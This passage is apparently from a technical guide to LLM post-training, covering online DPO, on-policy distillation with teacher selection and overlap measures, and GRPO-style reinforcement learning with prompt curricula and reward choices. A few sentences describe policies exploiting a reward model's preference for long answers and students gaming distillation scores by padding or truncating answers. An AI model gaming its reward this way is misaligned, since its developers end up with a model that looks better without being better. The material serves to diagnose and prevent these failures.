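The choice of prompts mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics prompts together gave 57.3 on MATH-500 and raised Arena-Hard to 57.1, compared with 50.4 from chat alone. Training on chat first and then mathematics gave 54.7 on MATH-500, while the reverse order gave 33.3. A team that needs both skills should mix the prompts or train on mathematics last.

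### Why fresh pairs help

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains the advantage through coverage, which measures how well a policy's samples represent the answers an ideal policy would give. If a model almost always answers 16.50, most of its pairs contain two wrong answers and carry little information about the right one. A large enough batch still moves the policy somewhat closer to the ideal, so the next batch contains more informative pairs and the policy improves faster. Pairs sampled from a fixed starting model don't become more informative as training continues.

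The theory puts a number on this. Let C be the coverage threshold, roughly the number of pairs needed before learning from the starting model gets under way. Let R bound the distance from the starting model to the ideal one, and let ε be the error that remains at the end. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the worst-case numbers of pairs are

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^{2}},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\!\left(\frac{R^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

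With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, offline training needs 100,000 pairs and on-policy training about 3,900. Both need the initial C pairs, but offline training multiplies that number by the full factor required for precision, which is 100 here. The proof assumes a simple policy class and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real language model.

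Two experiments gave results in the same direction. In the first, Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B to summarize posts, using labels from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The on-policy version sampled new pairs in each of five rounds, while the offline version made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Across five repetitions, the on-policy version improved strongly, while the offline version levelled off early and got worse after its first pass. This is a cleaner comparison than Guo and colleagues' because both versions used the same reward model and began with the same pairs.

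The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 32.0 per cent to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 over three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3 after three passes over fixed pairs. Refreshing the pairs twice therefore gave a lead of about four points, which fits Meta's finding that training doesn't have to be fully online.

### Whether GRPO does better elsewhere

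Online DPO and RL are mathematically similar, which is a reason to expect similar results. Sun and colleagues put DPO and an RL algorithm called RLOO into one general loss, whose updates raise or lower the log-probability of each rollout. The algorithms differ in how they weight the rollouts. For example, DPO ignores how much better the preferred answer is. Kim and colleagues tested a version that uses this information in the chat experiment above. It reached 44.0 per cent, compared with 45.4 without it, so ignoring the size of the difference did no visible harm.

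*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but tested DPO only as an offline method. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO reached 58.0 per cent, SFT 54.4 and DPO 49.8. At 0.5 billion, GRPO scored slightly below the best offline methods and cost 46 times as much. The results support the case for fresh answers but leave online DPO untested. The study also tried 20 variants of DPO on the larger model, in 100 runs. None was significantly better than the original, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse. A team with a fixed budget for experiments would probably gain more from fresher pairs than from searching for a better loss.

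*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a difference in the opposite direction. The researchers fine-tuned a language model that writes plans for an agent, and the agent's success rate was 0.21 with DPO and 0.18 with GRPO. They attribute the difference to the task, which amounts to choosing the better of several plans. However, DPO left 166 instructions unsolved and GRPO left 175, a gap small enough to be chance. Neither study overturns the parity that Meta found or extends it to larger models.

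### How training goes wrong

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer (33) a probability of 0.2, the rejected answer (16.50) 0.6, and all other answers together 0.2. If training changes these to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.85, the correct answer becomes half as likely, and the lost probability goes to answers that appear in no pair. Yet the gap grows from 0 to 1.8, and with β = 0.5 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.34.

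Online sampling should limit any fall in the probability of preferred answers, because the policy soon samples the answers it has moved towards and the judge can reject them. A common extra safeguard is to add an SFT loss on the preferred answer. In Meta's mathematics runs, the probability of preferred answers did not fall much, and adding the loss did not help. It makes sense to track the log-probability of preferred answers from the start and add the SFT loss only if the log-probability falls.

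Some prompts yield no pair at all. With a verifier, a pair requires at least one correct and one wrong answer. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both is

$$1-p^{n}-(1-p)^{n}$$

For the shirt problem, with p = 0.2, the chance of getting a usable pair is 32 per cent with two attempts and 83 per cent with eight. If the model solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, the chance with eight is just 8 per cent. Meta's researchers had to skip roughly half of their mathematics prompts in each batch. GRPO has the same problem, because it gets no training signal from a group in which every reward is the same. Choosing problems of medium difficulty helps both methods. With a reward model, there is nearly always a best and a worst answer, but if their scores are close, the label may be mostly noise.

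Meta's DPO runs also often diverged without warning. The researchers traced this to Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each update. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant, and if that constant is too small, the updates stay large even when the gradient is close to zero. Raising the constant made training more stable. Doing so also slows learning, but a higher learning rate can make up for it.

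Answer length can drift in either direction. At the start of the mathematics runs, short answers were more likely to be correct than long ones, and in some runs the policy learned to write ever shorter answers until its accuracy fell. Refreshing the reference model along with the generating model prevented this. In chat, answers grew longer because the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers. The researchers therefore chose the checkpoint with the highest reward after correcting for length.

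Kim and colleagues advise against refreshing the reference model, because each refresh lets the policy move away from a reference that has already moved. After K complete rounds, the effect is the same as dividing β by K. In the shirt problem with β = 1, the probability of the correct answer is 0.40 after one round and 0.9998 after ten. This concentration on correct answers may be welcome when a reliable verifier supplies the reward, but with a reward model the policy also concentrates on whatever that model scores too highly. Kim and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in chat with REBEL, a related method that refreshes its reference. Its win rate peaked at 43.8 per cent in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. Meta's choices are consistent with this distinction, since it refreshed the reference for mathematics but kept it fixed for chat.

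The policy's answers also became less varied during the mathematics runs, under both online DPO and GRPO, and an added reward for variety did not reliably prevent this. With less variety, fewer prompts get both a correct and a wrong answer, so there can be fewer usable pairs as training goes on. The share of skipped prompts is easy to record, and a rising share is a sign that the run needs harder problems or should stop.

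Meta's settings for online DPO offer a starting point for models of a similar size:

| Setting | Mathematics with a verifier | Chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Random correct and random wrong answer | Highest and lowest score |
| β | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Adam's constant | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Limit on gradient size | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Reference model | Refreshed with the generating model | Fixed |
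| Largest s that worked | 100 | 10 |
| Prompts per update | 64 | 32 |

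## Running on-policy distillation and picking a teacher

A team that can read a teacher's token probabilities can run OPD with only a small change to an ordinary RL program. Picking the teacher is harder. In several 2026 experiments, the strongest available teacher did not produce the best student, and sometimes made the student worse.

### Scoring an answer token by token

OPD minimises the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher over the student's own rollouts. For a prompt x and a rollout y, the loss is

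$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the student, π_T the teacher, y_t the token at position t and y_<t the text before it. Reversing the sign of each term gives that token's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update:

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The update makes the token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student did (a positive advantage), and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one.

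Suppose the shirt problem asks only for the discounted price, which is 30 dollars, and the student answers "It costs 15 dollars". With made-up probabilities, the four scores are:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| costs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| dollars | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

Almost the whole correction falls on "15", while "dollars" earns a small reward although the answer is wrong.

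These scores cover only the tokens that the student wrote. Suppose that at the third position the student gives "15" a probability of 0.6, "30" a probability of 0.3 and everything else 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. Writing "30" would have earned +1.15. Averaged over what the student might write, the advantage is −1.61, which is the negative of the exact reverse KL divergence at that position. Scoring only the sampled token therefore gives the right value on average, though with some noise.

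Song and Zheng point out that a negative score also makes "15" less likely without indicating which token should replace it. The probability shifts mostly to tokens the student already rates as likely. This works here because "30" is the student's second choice, but if the student almost never wrote "30", the update would do little to make it more likely. Some programs therefore compare the two models on the student's k most likely tokens at each position. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Zuo and colleagues found that single sampled tokens worked about as well as k = 4, 16 or 64. Only k = 1, which always uses the student's most likely token, was clearly worse.

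### The training loop

OPD repeats four steps:

1. Sample rollouts from the student and record the log-probability of each token.
2. Run the teacher once over each finished rollout to get its log-probabilities for the same tokens.
3. Subtract the student's values from the teacher's to get the advantages.
4. Update the student with the RL loss, treating the advantages as fixed numbers.

Adapting an RL program for on-policy distillation can take a single-line change. Many RL programs already compute a KL penalty against a reference model, and Thinking Machines replaced that reference with the teacher. In principle, each token should also get credit for the scores of the tokens it leads to, but the company left this out because it didn't improve results in practice. Thinking Machines' default batch has 64 prompts with four rollouts each.

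More prompts may be better than more rollouts per prompt. With the total number of rollouts held constant, *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy from one rollout per prompt than from two or eight. The prompts need no answers, and their difficulty matters little. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026), students trained on mathematics problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts finished with nearly the same accuracy as students trained on problems it never solved. Dropping problems that the student already solved every time raised accuracy by about half a point.

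Rollout length matters more. Because every token has its own score, training can use rollouts that stop before the final answer. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) trained only on the opening part of each rollout and matched full OPD with a fraction of the computation. Li, Zuo and colleagues tried six length limits between 500 and 15,000 tokens. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best, while runs at 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training.

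They also had the teacher finish incomplete student solutions. This improved accuracy by 37 points when the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000. If the teacher can no longer bring a solution to a correct answer, it probably gives the student poor guidance on how to continue. Length can also distort training when a student raises its average score by padding answers or cutting them short.

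### From DAgger to Qwen3

The idea of correcting a learner in situations it reaches by itself comes from DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm from 2010. DAgger collects the expert's choices in those situations, adds them to the training data and trains the learner again. Two methods brought this approach to language models in 2023. GKD lets developers choose what share of the training text the student generates and how to measure the student's distance from the teacher. MiniLLM minimises the reverse KL divergence over whole answers, so it also accounts for how each token affects later ones.

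The choice between forward and reverse KL affects what the student learns. SFT on a teacher's answers minimises forward KL. If the teacher solves half of its discount problems by subtracting and half by multiplying, forward KL penalises a student that neglects either method. Reverse KL penalises only what the teacher would rarely write, so the student can use just one of the methods.

The Qwen3 Technical Report (2025) describes training smaller models first on larger models' answers and then with OPD. OPD raised one model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0 to 74.4 per cent. RL from the same starting point reached 67.6 per cent and took about ten times as many GPU hours. This result led Thinking Machines to try OPD on an 8-billion-parameter student that had already been trained on 400,000 example answers. Its score on the same test rose from 60 to 70 per cent in about 150 steps.

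### Restoring what fine-tuning erased

OPD can also repair damage from earlier training. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions well. It started from Qwen3-8B and used SFT to teach it the documents. It then tested the model on questions about them and on IFEval, a test of instruction following:

| Model | Document questions | Instruction following |
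|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same model after OPD | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone cut the model's instruction-following score by nearly half. Mixing in chat answers written by the original model made the drop smaller, but no mixture prevented it. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, also did not prevent the drop, and the model learned less about the documents.

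The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the model trained on the 70–30 mixture as the student. The prompts came from a general chat dataset unrelated to the documents. OPD recovered four of the six lost points in instruction following. Document knowledge also rose by five points, although the teacher hadn't been trained on the documents. The student may already have held these facts and become better at using them to answer questions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

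Forgetting happens because SFT makes the example tokens more likely, and its loss contains nothing that protects behaviour on other prompts. Instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate even when Thinking Machines ran SFT on answers sampled from Qwen3-32B itself. On average, such samples should leave the model unchanged, but each batch differs from the average by chance, so the first update moves the model slightly. The remaining samples then come from an older version of the model, and the errors build up. OPD draws new samples after each update and keeps the teacher fixed, so the teacher's scores push the student back if it drifts.

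The same pull can erase a skill a team wants to keep. Li, Zuo and colleagues took JustRL-1.5B, a model made by running RL on R1-Distill-1.5B, and distilled it on mathematics problems with the older model as teacher. The student lost nearly everything it had gained from RL. The company assistant may have avoided this loss because none of the prompts concerned the company's documents.

Distillation can still damage a skill that the prompts don't involve. Li, Kong and colleagues found that a teacher descended from the same model as the student influences it well beyond the subject of the prompts. One such teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was strong in mathematics but weaker than their student in science, and distilling from it on mathematics prompts alone pushed the student's science score below its starting point. A team that restores an old skill this way should therefore keep testing the new one.

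### When a stronger teacher teaches less

Wang and colleagues distilled four teachers into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a student with no post-training. The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of each trained further with GRPO. The strongest teacher, Qwen3-4B with GRPO, produced the worst student, whose accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed near 2 per cent during training.

The final scores differed less. Across seven mathematics tests, the student averaged 26.7 with the strongest teacher and 28.1 with the 1.7-billion-parameter GRPO teacher. When the researchers capped extreme advantages, the averages were 28.1 and 28.6. The order reversed when the student was the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged 34.4 on four competition tests with the larger GRPO teacher and 33.4 with the smaller one. This student matched the smaller teacher's own average of 33.4 but remained about 20 points below the larger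 teacher's 54.0.

*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) reports a much starker reversal. The student, a 9-billion-parameter model, scored 7.1 out of 100 on hard programming problems. One teacher, a copy of the student that Ma had improved with RL, scored 14.7, and two other teachers scored 30.4 and 35.0. After ten updates, the student reached 13.6 with its own improved copy as teacher. With either of the stronger models, it fell below 4, and its reasoning shrank from more than 50,000 tokens per problem to about 1,500. A test in mathematics gave a milder result in the same direction. A 1.5-billion-parameter student rose from 47.4 to 55.2 per cent with an RL-trained version of itself, but only to 48.2 per cent with a stronger 32-billion-parameter teacher.

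Size alone is not a reliable guide to choosing a teacher. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 base models as students, each with teachers of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The largest teacher was not the best for any of them. For the 4-billion-parameter student, replacing the 8-billion-parameter teacher with the 32-billion-parameter one lowered accuracy from 32.7 to 29.3 per cent.

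A useful teacher seems to need both a way of writing that the student can follow and skills that the student lacks. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) compares three teachers that separate these conditions, using R1-Distill-1.5B as the student. R1-Distill-7B, a larger model with the same kind of training, added 2.8 points. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that had also had RL added 6.3. JustRL-1.5B, which is the student itself after RL, added 12.0. The second and third teachers both had new skills to teach, and the third wrote most like the student.

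Teachers trained with RL may be easier to learn from than those trained with SFT, because RL changes the model less. *Train4Merge* (2026) compared RL-trained and SFT-trained teachers that had similar skill and came from the same starting model. The RL-trained teachers had changed less from that model and produced better students. This supports the common practice of merging RL-trained specialists through OPD.

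For a single skill, an RL-trained copy of the student is an odd choice of teacher, because a team that has built one can deploy it directly. Ma's student scored about a point below its teacher, which had taken far more training to create. Such a teacher is useful when a team wants to merge several specialists or repair a damaged model, or when someone has already published an RL-trained descendant of the student.

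A larger teacher can still be the better choice when the aim is the best possible small model. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues found that students closed 71 and 77 per cent of the gap to their teacher when the teacher was an RL-trained copy of the student, but only 13 to 48 per cent when it was a larger model. However, the biggest improvement in the study, 22.8 points, came from training a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter, RL-trained teacher. The student closed less than half of the gap, but the gap was very wide. The students' final scores are therefore a better basis for choosing a teacher than the share of the gap closed, which favors teachers that are only slightly better than the student.

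### Measuring the match before training

Several measures try to predict how well a teacher will suit a student. Wang and colleagues propose informativeness, which compares the teacher's scores for correct and wrong rollouts:

$$I=\mathbb{E}\big[\bar{A}\mid\text{correct}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\bar{A}\mid\text{wrong}\big]$$

Ā is the average advantage per token in a rollout, which is −0.69 in the four-token example. Informativeness is the average Ā of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. If correct answers average −0.10 and wrong ones −0.69, informativeness is 0.59, so the teacher tends to score correct answers higher. Negative informativeness means that the teacher's scores push the student towards wrong answers. The strongest teacher in the experiment had negative informativeness throughout training. The best teacher's informativeness started negative but later became positive.

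A teacher with positive informativeness can still fail. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that their student learned well from JustRL-1.5B but learned nothing from R1-Distill-7B. Given pairs of one correct and one wrong rollout, the successful teacher scored the correct one higher in 73 per cent of pairs and the failing teacher in 75 per cent. They suspect that the failing teacher's token scores pull the student in conflicting directions and partly cancel, but they haven't tested this. Measuring informativeness also requires a way to tell correct answers from wrong ones, so a team without a verifier may not be able to do it.

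Ma ranks teachers by the average log-probability they give to the student's reasoning. This ranking picked the better teacher in both of Ma's experiments, and Ma had registered the mathematics prediction in advance. The student's own log-probabilities are the same whichever teacher scores the text, so ranking teachers this way is the same as choosing the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence. But for two of the three students that Acikgoz and colleagues tested, the teacher with the smallest divergence gave the lowest accuracy. In their tests, the share of the student's tokens that receive a positive advantage identified the best teacher for two of the three students.

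The overlap ratio compares what the two models would write next. At each position in the student's rollouts, it takes each model's k most likely tokens and calculates the share that appears in both lists:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|S_k\cap T_k|}{k}$$

S_k is the student's list of top k tokens, and T_k is the teacher's. Suppose that after "It costs" the student's top four tokens are "15", "30", "25" and "10", and the teacher's are "30", "only", "15" and "about". Two of the four match, so the overlap is 50 per cent. The final figure is the average over all positions.

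Li, Zuo and colleagues found that the overlap between the student's and teacher's lists of most likely tokens rose from about 72 to 91 per cent in a successful run but stayed flat in a failing one. The shared tokens held 97 to 99 per cent of each model's probability. Training on those tokens alone worked nearly as well as training on the student's full list, while training on only the unshared tokens worked much less well. On-policy distillation therefore seems to work mostly by shifting probability among tokens that are already likely under both models.

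High overlap alone doesn't make a good teacher, because a model that has learned nothing new can also agree with the student. Comparing overlap across different prompts can also mislead. Li, Zuo and colleagues got better results with prompts from the teacher's own RL training, even though these prompts lowered the overlap. Overlap is most useful for comparing teachers on the same prompts with the same k, alongside evidence that each teacher can do something the student can't.

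### When old rollouts work better than new ones

Newly sampled answers helped online DPO, but they can hurt distillation when the student and teacher differ greatly. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler method called Semi-OPD. The student writes all its rollouts before training starts, and the teacher scores them once. Training reuses this fixed set with the same loss as OPD. The advantages still change because the program recomputes the student's probabilities at every step.

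The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, compared the two methods on 17 pairs of student and teacher, with models from 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. Semi-OPD did better in 14 pairs. Its lead tended to shrink as the initial overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.73. The table shows some of the pairs, with the lead averaged over the whole of training:

| Student | Teacher | Initial overlap (k = 64) | Semi-OPD's lead, in points |
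|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.9% | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 62.5% | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 63.4% | +5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | +1.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 79.7% | −1.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −0.7 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | Its mathematics specialist | 89.3% | +0.1 |

The full results look more like two clusters than a steady trend. In the nine pairs with an overlap below 64 per cent, Semi-OPD led by 1.5 to 7.6 points. In the eight pairs above 69 per cent, neither method led by more than 1.4 points. All nine low-overlap students were Qwen3 models, so something specific to that family may explain part of the pattern. Four of the 14 wins were by less than a point. Still, Semi-OPD was never much less accurate than OPD, and it trained up to 11 times faster.

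Zhao, Fu and colleagues think that useful rollouts must stay close to both the student and the teacher. OPD keeps them close to the current student. But when the two models differ, the student's rollouts often grow longer during training and move away from what the teacher would write, which makes the teacher's scores less reliable. The student's initial rollouts are usually shorter and avoid this problem. This could also explain the contrast with online DPO, where a verifier can still recognise a correct answer even when the rest of the solution is unlike its training text.

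The rollouts must also come from the student. Semi-OPD beat training on teacher-written rollouts in both pairs where the two were compared. Complete solutions also worked better than just their first quarter, even with the same total number of training tokens. Cutting rollouts short may therefore help when OPD makes them too long, but hurt when complete rollouts are already of moderate length.

Semi-OPD needs a student that can already write sensible solutions. When the student was a base model, its first attempts were too weak and OPD performed better. For an instruction-tuned student that has low overlap with its teacher, Semi-OPD is the better method to start with. Switching to OPD afterwards is worthwhile only when overlap is high. In low-overlap pairs, the switch brought the student back to the level that OPD reaches by itself.

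### Whether to train on the teacher's answers first

Experiments disagree on whether it helps to train the student briefly on the teacher's answers before OPD, which should bring the student closer to the teacher. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), this warm-up raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on MATH-500 from 77.6 to 79.3 per cent. The gain is only a little over twice the standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 points, but the warm-up also helped with a second teacher and on two other tests. Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that a warm-up lowered the final accuracy of two students.

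The two studies used the warm-up with different methods, which may explain their disagreement. Sang and colleagues added it to OPD, while Zhao, Fu and colleagues saw the loss when it came before Semi-OPD. Both results can be true, because a warm-up may help OPD by reducing the mismatch that makes fresh rollouts deteriorate, and Semi-OPD already avoids much of that problem. In the Nvidia study, a warm-up followed by Semi-OPD still beat OPD alone. The starting models are a less clear explanation. Zhao, Fu and colleagues used post-trained Qwen3 models. Sang and colleagues call their student "cold", but they name it as Qwen3-1.7B, which is normally the post-trained version.

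Across other studies, the starting model does seem to matter:

| Study | Student before the warm-up | Result with the warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Zuo and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Higher accuracy throughout OPD |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4% instead of 33.6% |
| Zhao, Zhao and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B, post-trained | 40.2% instead of 42.7% |
| Zhao, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, post-trained | 22.6% instead of 22.7% |

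Base models have the most to gain from a warm-up, because they have not yet learned to write solutions in the teacher's style. A post-trained student already has a style that works, and a warm-up may replace it with a less suitable one. Even for a base model, a warm-up doesn't make OPD the best method. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) gave base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters a warm-up, and GRPO still overtook OPD. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy declined during OPD even when its teacher was the model that had written the warm-up answers.

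OPD is riskier for a student that has already had RL. Acikgoz and colleagues prepared one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with RL instead of SFT. Its accuracy fell from 38.5 per cent, 3.6 points below its teacher's, to 28.4 per cent during OPD. Its distribution moved steadily closer to the teacher's over the same period, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the student is improving.

A warm-up on a weaker teacher's answers is also risky. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a 0.5-billion-parameter specialist to teach students with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The warm-up lowered their results by 6.6, 15.7 and 19.4 points, respectively, because imitation pulled each student down to roughly the teacher's level before OPD began.

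When a warm-up is worth trying, it can be brief. In Acikgoz and colleagues' experiments, the benefit stopped growing after 75 to 150 steps, around when the loss on held-out answers levelled off. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple-OPD* that a teacher's wrong solutions prepared the student about as well as its right ones, which suggests that the student mainly picks up the teacher's way of reasoning. A team can therefore generate warm-up answers without a verifier to filter them.

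## Running reinforcement learning

If a team has a verifier or reward model that can score new rollouts, it can use RL to train on the scores directly, without turning them into preference pairs. RL works with almost any numerical reward, but the model learns only from prompts whose rollouts receive different rewards. A run can also improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse.

### From rewards to updates

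A verifier returns a number but doesn't show how a change in the model's parameters would have changed that number. The policy gradient gets round this. For each rollout, the training program computes the change in parameters that would make the rollout more likely, multiplies it by the reward and averages the results. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as

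$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Raw rewards make these updates noisy. If every rollout received a reward of 1, there would be nothing to learn, yet each update would still make the sampled rollouts more likely. These changes cancel out only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward removes much of the noise without changing the average update. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus this baseline.

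Generating rollouts is slow, so many programs make several updates from one batch. PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits how much a single batch can change the policy. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

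where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token that started at 0.50 stops contributing to the update once a positive advantage has raised it to 0.60 or a negative one has lowered it to 0.40. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the limit has no effect.

PPO estimates advantages with a second network, which predicts the reward from each point in the text. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without this network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and measures each reward r against the group:

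$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the shirt problem, and two of them end in 33. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43:

| Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | Every token becomes more likely |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | Every token becomes less likely |

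The total upward push on the two correct solutions equals the total downward push on the six wrong ones. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so training lowers the probability of a correct tax step when it appears in a wrong solution. Such steps also appear in correct solutions, so these errors partly cancel over many groups, but this takes many rollouts. In the experiments in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), RL improved a 4-billion-parameter student more slowly than OPD did, but kept improving after OPD had levelled off.

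### Why RL needs some success to start from

Like online DPO, GRPO needs both correct and wrong solutions to a problem, because otherwise every advantage is zero. The chance that a group of eight contains both is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, the same formula as for a usable pair. This is 99 per cent at p = 0.5 but only about 15 per cent at p = 0.02. Sampling 32 rollouts instead of eight raises the chance at p = 0.02 to 48 per cent, but takes four times the compute. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies rare successes. A single correct solution in eight gets an advantage of +2.65, while four correct solutions in eight get +1 each.

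No sampling method helps when p is zero. The team then needs easier problems, a reward that gives partial credit, or a round of SFT or distillation before reinforcement learning. If SFT raises p from 0.02 to 0.2, the chance of a mixed group rises from 15 to 83 per cent.

Uninformative groups are common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B attempt 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems eight times each. The model failed every attempt on 34 per cent of the problems and solved another 17 per cent every time, so about half of the problems gave GRPO nothing to learn from.

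### Choosing prompts that still teach

The simplest response is to remove these problems before training, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a filter applied once goes out of date as the model changes. Dynamic sampling, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced in *DAPO* (2025), filters during training. It generates groups of rollouts, discards any group whose rollouts all receive the same reward, and continues until the batch is full. This keeps the selection up to date as the model learns, but it uses computation on rollouts that are then discarded.

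Koyluoglu's curriculum tries to predict the useful prompts before generating anything. It sorts problems into nine bins by how many of the eight initial attempts succeeded. During training, it estimates how much the rewards in each bin currently vary and draws mostly from the bins that vary most. It occasionally returns to neglected bins in case the model has improved. With eight prompts per step and eight rollouts for each, the methods compare as follows:

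| Prompt selection | Accuracy on new problems | Training groups with equal rewards | Rollouts generated per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 37.5% | – | – |
| Random | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Filtered once before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Koyluoglu's curriculum | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| Dynamic sampling | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

This batch shape was one of the two where the curriculum helped most. Across ten shapes, the curriculum beat random selection by an average of 0.6 points, but it did worse than random selection in three of the four shapes with only four prompts per step. Its lead was unrelated to the share of uninformative groups it removed. The lead was larger when each step contained problems of more varied difficulty, so a filter that keeps too narrow a range of difficulty may lose part of the benefit.

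The learning rate can matter more than the choice of prompts. With four prompts and four rollouts per prompt, doubling the learning rate cut accuracy with randomly selected prompts from 41.0 to 36.9 per cent, below the untrained model's accuracy. A team should therefore tune the learning rate before investing in a curriculum.

Dynamic sampling may also take less time than the number of rollouts suggests, because a program can generate extra short answers while it waits for the longest one in each batch. A team can start with a one-off filter, which takes the least compute, as long as it doesn't discard unsolved problems for good. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20 per cent of the queries went from equal to mixed rewards during training.

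### Which reward suits which task

RL can use three main kinds of reward:

| Reward | What it measures | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Whether the answer is correct, or how many tests it passes | Mathematics, code, formal proofs, agent tasks with a checkable result |
| Reward model | How much people would probably like the answer | Chat, style, general helpfulness |
| Rubric score | How many listed criteria the answer meets, according to a language model | Reports, advice and other long answers with checkable parts |

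Tasks may need filtering or rewriting before a verifier can grade them reliably. Lanchantin and colleagues removed proofs from their mathematics data because they can't be checked by matching final answers, and multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the right option. The DAPO team had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. For example, if an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the model changed the problem so that the answer was a + b + c.

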